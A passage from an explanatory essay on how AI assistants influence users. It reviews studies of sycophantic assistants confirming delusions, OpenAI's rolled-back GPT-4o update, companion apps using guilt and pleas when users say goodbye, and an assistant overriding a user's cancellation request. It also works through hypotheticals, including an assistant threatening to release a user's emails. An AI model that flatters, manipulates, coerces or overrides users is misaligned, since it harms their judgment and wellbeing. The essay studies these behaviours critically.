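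In cases of reality distortion, the assistant most often endorsed what the user already suspected, with words like "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". It seldom invented facts. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and others believed they were prophets. Many wanted to know what a third person was thinking, and the assistant took the timing of a text message as a sign of love. These conversations tended to escalate, as users built further claims on each confirmation.

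For value judgments, the assistant typically judged people it knew only from the user's description, calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". For actions, it typically wrote complete messages for users to send to a romantic interest or a relative, sometimes with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some users sent a message that Claude had written or coached them on, then came back and said "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most users who had adopted a false belief kept believing it, although some had ended relationships or lost money because of it.

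The search found no cases in which people had adopted distorted value judgments. This is only weak evidence that such cases don't occur, because people whose values have shifted may see nothing to complain about.

### Users approved of the flagged conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average.

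Approval fell well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values. This is less informative than it seems because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average approval.

A thumbs-up applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious assistant. Still, if users found such replies unpleasant, we would expect lower ratings. Training on approval can reward a model for influencing people, so the researchers also tested a preference model. This kind of model scores replies by how much people are expected to like them, and its scores serve as a reward during training. The one tested was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

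One test of a preference model used 360 prompts that were likely to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt 32 times, and the preference model selected the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of these replies. The share of selected answers that were disempowering would rise as the sets grew if the model rewarded disempowerment, and fall if it penalized it. The share hardly changed, so the preference model seems less harmful than raw thumbs-up data, but training with it wouldn't remove the problem.

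Another model classified replies as disempowering or not, but did so inconsistently. A phrase like "but you know best" sometimes led it to classify a reply as not disempowering, even though it classified similar advice without the phrase as disempowering. Such a phrase may make little difference to someone who has already decided to do as the assistant says.

### What one week of transcripts leaves out

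The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude. They also couldn't tell whether a user who asked for a verdict on her marriage had already discussed it with friends. Both gaps matter more for values than for beliefs, because values become apparent over many decisions.

The results also come from one company's product. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users, and companion apps could have much higher rates of attachment.

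In the conversations with feedback, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had just released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the rise continued over several months, so the new models can't fully explain it. Personal topics became more common too, but the rates also rose within those topics. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving feedback. As models make fewer basic errors, users also have fewer to report, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which makes it harder to attribute the rise to the models alone.

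### Flattery with no aim to persuade

A sycophantic assistant supports whichever choice the user already favors. If Dana leans towards taking the job, it tells her that she has earned it, and if she leans towards staying, it tells her that family comes first. It may leave her much surer of a view she had hoped to test.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is the best-documented case in a deployed product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. By 27 April, it could see that the model was urging impulsive actions as well as flattering people. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

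OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

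In an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy partly to training on users' feedback. The company also found that users' stored memories sometimes made sycophancy worse. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry has this problem and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies train models.

OpenAI didn't report what the flattery did to its users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured such effects in experiments. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

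In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 Americans each talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. One version endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

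In the other two experiments, participants played the person whom the forum had blamed in a written dispute. The effects were larger in these experiments, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no difference to these effects. Cheng and colleagues had reported one of these experiments, along with the live chats, in a 2025 preprint of the same title. For the journal version, they added the other, in which some participants believed that a human had written the reply. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

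None of the experiments had a neutral condition. The researchers tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. The results therefore measure the difference between the effects of endorsement and criticism, and some of that difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so a few participants may have been right to feel justified.

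Even so, many participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". They had asked for an outside opinion and didn't realize the chatbot was repeating their own. Its replies changed how they judged one dispute, but the experiments don't show whether months of such replies would make someone value apology less.

### What companion apps say at goodbye

Many companion apps earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or purchases, so the companies behind them have a commercial reason to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user tries to leave. They first found that users said goodbye to chatbots in 11% to 23% of conversations across three sets of records, and more often in longer conversations.

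The researchers then tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
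| Flourish | 0% |

The first five averaged 37.4%. The result for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can operate without such appeals.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion either wished them a peaceful day or used one of five tactics from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

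| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| A demand for an answer before the user goes | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
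| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |

(In another 3% of the manipulative replies, the app simply ignored the goodbye. Some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The hint made them curious, while the others mainly made them angry, so they wrote back to object. Enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Of 250 participants who kept writing after one of these tactics, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave, many politely, including one who told the companion to take care of itself.

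The hint kept people longest, and it is also the tactic that a legal ban on feigned distress is least likely to cover. It was fairly uncommon in the apps, while the most common tactic was one of the weakest. If the companies had tuned their farewells to keep people as long as possible, we would expect the most effective tactics to be the most common. Some of these lines may come from models imitating clingy characters in fiction, but a company that leaves them in still profits from them.

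An extra minute is a small harm, and the participants had known the companion for only 15 minutes. Guilt had no measurable effect on them, but it may matter more in long relationships. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites Replika users who felt guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. The paper suggests that such relationships are hard to leave partly because they have no natural end. This is a hypothesis, but it fits someone like Owen, who hears the plea every night.

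According to the HBS AI Institute, curiosity was less effective at keeping people talking when they sensed an intent to manipulate them. In a final experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticize it to others, especially when the companion was needy or coercive. A company that measured only time spent in the app would miss these reactions.

### Choosing to defer, or losing one's judgment

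Anthropic interprets the Claude study as mostly showing people who chose to defer to the model, accepting its judgment in place of their own. Users asked "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", usually accepted the answer, and seldom pushed back. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their judgment, and says Claude went along with this instead of redirecting them.

This reading has much in its favor. Patients defer to doctors and children to parents, and Sharma and colleagues state that deference isn't disempowering in itself. Someone who dislikes writing may be happy to send a birthday message that Claude drafted, and it would be patronizing to count that as a loss of autonomy. An assistant that answered every request for advice by asking what the user thinks would also be tiresome.

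But users who ask a chatbot for its view don't choose what kind of answer they get. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned people to a chatbot that endorsed their conduct in a quarrel or one that disapproved of it, and the assignment affected how people judged their own conduct. These people consented to discuss their quarrel, but hardly to have a chatbot repeat their own opinion as if it were impartial.

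Asking an AI for guidance can also be a sign that something is already wrong. Some users in the study asked whether to shower or eat first, and one said "I can't think for myself anymore". The potential for distortion rose with users' vulnerability and with their reliance on the AI. This is only a correlation, and people in a crisis may sensibly ask for more help. But Pritler was also willing, and English judges set aside his gift because he had no independent advice. A user's willingness seems to be equally weak evidence that an AI's influence is acceptable.

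People may also accept a decision that the assistant has changed. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that rely too much on what they know of a user's past, which is nearly the opposite of sycophancy. For some of the 360 people in the experiment, the assistant was supposed to write a cancellation letter but wrote one requesting a suspension, and 75% of them sent it. Most of those who sent it may have come to prefer a suspension, or not have minded, but 11 said they still wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters did what the senders had asked for.

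Knox and colleagues describe someone who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking, an example that resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Similarly, a user who asks for a verdict on her marriage may want an answer now but also want to be someone who makes up her own mind.

I think deliberate deference is the likelier explanation for many of the mild cases, but a poor one for the severe cases, in which people said they could no longer cope or decide alone. A single transcript isn't enough to tell where mild cases become severe. Researchers could follow consenting users for several months and randomly assign them to two groups. When users asked what to do, one group would get an answer at once, and the other would first be asked what matters to them. If the second group made much the same decisions as the first and found the question a nuisance, that would support Anthropic's reading.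 If they often decided differently and were still glad of it months later, the immediate answers had probably been replacing judgments users could make themselves.

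## Criteria for classifying an assistant's influence, tested on cases

Reviewers of an assistant's conversations have to decide which replies to object to. The simplest method would be to check each reply against a list of bad techniques, and researchers have compiled several such lists.

### Catalogues of techniques

El-Sayed and colleagues sort 37 features of AI systems under six mechanisms, which they rank by the risk of process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting carry the highest risk, and personalization carries the lowest. Building trust, seeming human and altering how choices are presented fall in between. The researchers call the ranking inexact, and some placements are debatable. They put "cherry-picking" facts in the middle group with defaults, although an assistant could mislead Dana as badly by hiding her father's falls as by lying to her.

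For *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) asked 164 people in the UK to rate 40 conversational techniques drawn from earlier research. They had started with 42 but dropped two that people in a pilot study didn't understand. Participants imagined someone trying to get money, unpaid work or help with a crime out of them. They placed each technique on a scale from persuasion (1) through manipulation (4) to coercion (7). They also rated, from 1 to 7, how harmful it was and how well it hid the speaker's intentions.

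| Technique | Persuasion to coercion | Harm | Hidden intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting logical reasons | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Being friendly and helpful | 3.0 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Compliments, praise or flattery | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Reminding someone of a commitment | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Making someone feel guilty | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Threats | 6.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |

A statistical analysis grouped 18 of the techniques with persuasion and 12 with manipulation and coercion, two categories it couldn't separate. The other ten, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, fitted both groups about equally well.

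Participants thought that friendliness hid a speaker's intentions much better than guilt or threats did. This fits poorly with the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because they applied the word mainly to techniques whose intent they could recognize. However, they were judging human persuaders and knew from the start that the speaker wanted something, while someone who asks an assistant for advice usually has no such warning.

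Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people aged 18 to 29 pairs of chatbot replies, without telling them that one reply in each pair was manipulative. When a chatbot slipped product recommendations into advice about sleep, 31 noticed. Only 19 noticed needless padding and 17 noticed excessive flattery. Others took the padding for thoroughness and the flattery for politeness. One participant found it "heart-warming" that a chatbot praised a user for stopping medication, then felt deceived when she considered the more cautious reply. Another didn't quite believe a flattering estimate of their IQ but still preferred it to an honest answer. The sample was small and young, and seeing two replies side by side probably made manipulation easier to spot than in an ordinary chat.

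Surveys can show how people use the word "manipulation", what they notice and what they expect from an assistant, but not whether an influence is acceptable. If half of users don't notice an assistant's flattery, it may be harmless politeness, or it may be influencing them very effectively.

### Seven questions

The name of a technique leaves out much of what makes it acceptable or not. Jenkins and colleagues point out that similar interventions can differ morally depending on whose interests they serve, what the user understands and whether the user can still choose freely. Shen and colleagues add that an otherwise acceptable nudge can become wrong if the user is vulnerable, the action is hard to reverse or one side has much more power. Combining these points with the philosophical, legal and experimental evidence gives seven questions to ask about any influence:

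1. Is it true and fairly selected? Philosophical argument explains why a slanted choice of true facts can wrong someone, and experiments on conspiracy theories show that mostly true statements can mislead. A reviewer should look for missing facts that the person would have wanted to consider.
2. Does it work through reasons the person can weigh? This rests mainly on philosophical accounts of manipulation. Nudge trials add that choices can shift, usually slightly, when people have learned nothing new.
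3. Would it survive disclosure of its aim? The evidence comes from experiments that revealed a model's instructions, tactics or sponsors to users.
4. Whose interest does it serve? The law on loyalty is relevant here, as are experiments in which chatbots promoted books and funds. Mathematical models add that a system can earn high satisfaction scores by changing what satisfies people.
5. Does it exploit distress, dependence or haste? Court decisions supply the clearest signs, and tests of companion apps show that such tactics occur in real products. Washington and Oregon have written some of them into law.
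6. Can the person refuse and reverse it? This draws on philosophical accounts of coercion, the dispute over nudges and the courts' power to undo a gift. People can refuse only if they know about the alternatives.
7. Did they ask for it, or would they approve the process? The support comes from philosophical work on autonomy, and from the mathematical model in which a welcome personal trainer and an unwelcome conspiracy feed had identical numbers. Approval counts for most when people give it beforehand and understand the method.

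Disclosing an influence may not remove it, and the disclosure question is not a prediction about whether the effect will last. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they felt about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The experiment could have missed a small benefit from the banner.

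To judge whether a reply survives disclosure, it makes more sense to ask whether people who knew its aim and method would still consider it a good reason than whether its effect persists. Once someone learns that a chatbot agrees with everybody, its agreement is no longer evidence that they behaved well. They may still feel vindicated, so this flattery would pass if the effect only had to persist.

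Reviewers will sometimes disagree about the answers, as two members of Smith's team did when they labelled the tactics in chatbot replies. They may agree more easily about interests and refusal, because they can look for a payment or try to cancel, but that would need testing.

### What each kind of influence can change

How closely to examine an influence also depends on what it changes. The table gives an example of each combination, and asterisks mark the ones that need the most care.

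| | Belief | Choice | Preference | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Dana learns that the clinic makes home visits* | She picks a train after seeing the timetable | She likes the job less once she knows the journey time | A user reads about animal pain and starts to care about it |
| Nudging | The first agency on a list seems the best | She sends the acceptance that was ready | She comes to prefer the agency that the assistant books by default | Every plan that an assistant drafts puts work first, and its user begins to live that way* |
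| Persuading | An argument convinces her that her father is safe alone | She declines after hearing good reasons | She warms to the idea of staying | An open argument leads her to put family before career* |
| Manipulating | She believes an invented medical forecast | She books a hotel because of a false shortage | Guilt makes a good job seem repellent | Months of flattery teach a man that he owes his family nothing* |
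| Coercing | Rare, since threats seldom convince anyone | She declines so that the assistant won't release her emails | She learns to like what she had to choose | Rare, but people may adapt over many years |

Manipulating someone's values is the most serious case, because it affects many later decisions and the person may come to approve of it. Nudges towards a value need care because each one looks trivial, and there is little evidence on whether their effects add up over years. The greater danger with open persuasion is restricting it too much, because a rule strict enough to prevent every change of values would also stop people from learning from a good argument. Informing people seems the safest kind of influence, but it can still mislead them by leaving something out.

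### Dana's five replies

The columns follow the order of the seven questions.

| Reply | Truth | Reasons | Disclosure | Interest | Weakness | Refusal | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about trains, remote work and the clinic | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Acceptance ready to send | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Unclear | Pass | Pass | Unclear |
| Open advice to decline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
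| Her father on the kitchen floor | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Unclear | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Threat to release her emails | Pass | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The threat passes three questions because the assistant may mean exactly what it says, its aim is already in the open, and avoiding exposure is a real reason to comply. The ready-made acceptance also passes three but is far less serious. Counting passes would therefore be a mistake, because a single failure can be decisive.

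The acceptance is easy to improve. The assistant could draft both answers, or wait until Dana has decided.

The open advice is acceptable because Dana asked for a view and can check the reasons. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of how well models support human agency, is stricter about important decisions. In one group of tests, a simulated user asks the model to make a major life decision and says they will act on the answer. The model scores well if it leaves the decision to the user. Dana's assistant recommends something but also says what would change its advice, so she still has to judge. The same reply would have been riskier if she had written "I'll do whatever you say".

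### Guilt on request

Tom has given up gambling. He asks his assistant to send him this message every payday: "You promised Lily you would never bet her birthday money again." Lily is his daughter, and he did promise.

Most of the people Muir and colleagues surveyed would classify guilt as manipulation, but they were imagining someone who wanted something from them. Tom chose this method for his own purpose. The reminder appeals to his feelings more than it gives him new reasons, but it is true, and he consented to it just as Dana consented to being shamed into running. If he relapses and falls into despair, the assistant should stop using guilt, because he asked for help with temptation, not for punishment.

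Suppose Tom also told the assistant to ignore him if he tried to cancel on a payday, and he now tries to do so. Yang objects to assistants that let a user's history override a current instruction without authorization, but accepts that a user may authorize an assistant to uphold a lasting rule, as Tom did. Still, Tom may now have a reason to cancel that he didn't foresee. A one-day delay that he agreed to in advance would respect both instructions, while a lock that he could never undo would prevent him from correcting a mistake.

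### A correction nobody asked for

Ravi asks for a packing list for a hike. He adds that he will shelter under a big oak if there is a storm, because lightning has already struck it and never strikes the same place twice.

Ravi didn't ask whether this was true, but he would surely want to know. The assistant should correct him in a sentence or two and then give him the list. Sturgeon and colleagues test for this by giving models a paragraph that contains one false claim and no request, and they penalize models that don't correct the claim. The correction supports Ravi's own aim of staying safe. It would be different if the assistant withheld the list until he agreed.

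An assistant can sometimes wait to correct a user. Suppose a widow asks for help with her husband's eulogy and writes that nothing could have saved him. The assistant has read his medical records, which suggest that an earlier scan might have saved him. It shouldn't assure her that she is right, but it can help with the eulogy without mentioning the scan. Its silence doesn't meet Breakey's conditions for rational manipulation, because it isn't trying to convince her of anything. If she asks, or is deciding whether to complain to the hospital, it should tell her what the records suggest.

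### A paid recommendation

An assistant recommends a care agency to Dana, saying that it has a good inspection report and charges less than most. Both statements are true, but the agency pays the assistant's maker for every booking, and nobody tells Dana about the payments.

The influence is unacceptable even if, as the company might reply, the agency is the best choice anyway. If the assistant would recommend the same agency without the payment, Dana has received good advice, but she needed to know about the payment to decide how far to trust it. If it would recommend a different one, the influence is much worse, because the reasons it gave her didn't decide the ranking and the company has deceived her.

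Almost everyone in the study by Shi and colleagues noticed the product recommendations, and only one of the 31 who noticed preferred the reply containing them. But Dana sees only one reply, on a subject where she expects recommendations. A "Sponsored" label would help, but keeping payments out of the ranking would protect her better.

### Months of agreement

Callum complains to his assistant about his sister Ruth most evenings. The assistant tells him that his anger makes sense and that she sounds selfish. After six months, he has stopped answering her calls and now thinks that people owe their families nothing.

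The assistant has no hidden aim. Callum started every conversation, enjoyed them and could have stopped at any time. A reviewer would probably find little wrong with one evening's chat, but the fault becomes clear over the whole series. The assistant has heard only Callum's side, yet it judges Ruth as if it knew the whole story, so it fails the question about fair selection. If he now relies on it instead of on friends who know both him and Ruth, it is also making him more dependent.

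Sharma and colleagues' definition of value judgment distortion includes confident moral verdicts that a user adopts without critical engagement. That fits Callum, even though he would say that his contempt is his own. His approval is weak evidence against this classification, because the same conversations shaped it. If he responds as people did in the experiment on personal conflicts, a warning label would probably make little difference.

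The assistant could instead say that it has heard only one side and ask how Ruth would describe their last argument. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest replies that include several perspectives or help users reason through questions. But the assistant shouldn't always defend the absent person. If Callum describes violence, inventing excuses for Ruth could put him in danger.

### An honest moral argument

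Ines asked how to cook a lobster and ended up caring about animal suffering. Her assistant passes on all seven questions. She brought up pain herself and tested the evidence the assistant gave her.

Suppose instead that she had asked only for a recipe, and the assistant had added a long argument against eating animals. Sturgeon and colleagues test a related behaviour with simulated users who hold odd values, such as caring more about palindromes than money. A model scores badly if it steers them back towards the money. Of the 25 models tested, Anthropic's models supported human agency best overall but did worst on these tests, so a model that is good at correcting facts may still be bad at leaving values alone. The researchers chose harmless values to avoid triggering models' safety training, so the results offer little evidence about whether an assistant should speak up when a user's value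 harms someone else.

A sentence about killing the lobster humanely would belong in a recipe, but a lecture that Ines had to scroll past would not. The lecture would still be a much smaller fault than lying to her.

Even when a user invites the argument, as she did, moral opinion could become more uniform without anyone being manipulated if one assistant has the same conversation with millions of people. A developer can't detect this by checking each transcript against the seven questions, but it could check whether the assistant argues the other side equally well when a user asks.

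### When the questions conflict

Tom's two instructions contradict each other, and Callum's wish for support conflicts with a fair account of Ruth. Resolving conflicts like these requires an order of priority.

Truth and the freedom to refuse should come first, because the other safeguards depend on them. People can't weigh reasons properly or give meaningful consent if the assistant has misled them, and they can't correct a bad decision if they can't back out of it. The ban on exploiting distress, dependence or haste should come next, since a person in that state may agree to almost anything. The criteria on commercial interest and disclosure should follow. A company may profit from good advice, but it should not let the profit change the advice or hide a payment the user would want to know about.

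A user's request carries less weight than these criteria but more than whether the influence works through reasons. Tom's informed request can therefore make a reminder acceptable even if it works mainly through guilt, but Callum's request for support can't justify giving him a one-sided picture that he believes is fair. Later approval should carry the least weight.

The best objection is that this order puts honesty above people's lives. Suppose a man with chest pains says he will call an ambulance only if the assistant promises that his wife won't find out. The assistant can't know that, but a false promise might save him.

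Baron's view of manipulation suggests that the need to save a life can outweigh the presumption against lying but doesn't remove it. The assistant should therefore try an honest reply first, such as "I can't promise that, but you can ask the staff not to tell her." If that fails and he may die within minutes, the lie seems defensible.

The exception has to stay narrow. The assistant that hid the falls from Dana also believed it was acting for her good. A rule for an assistant applies to millions of conversations, so even rare misjudgments would produce many lies. Users who knew about the exception might also trust the assistant less in an emergency. Someone who cares more about welfare than agency could accept all of this and still want a wider exception, and experiments cannot determine how much honesty is worth compared with a life.
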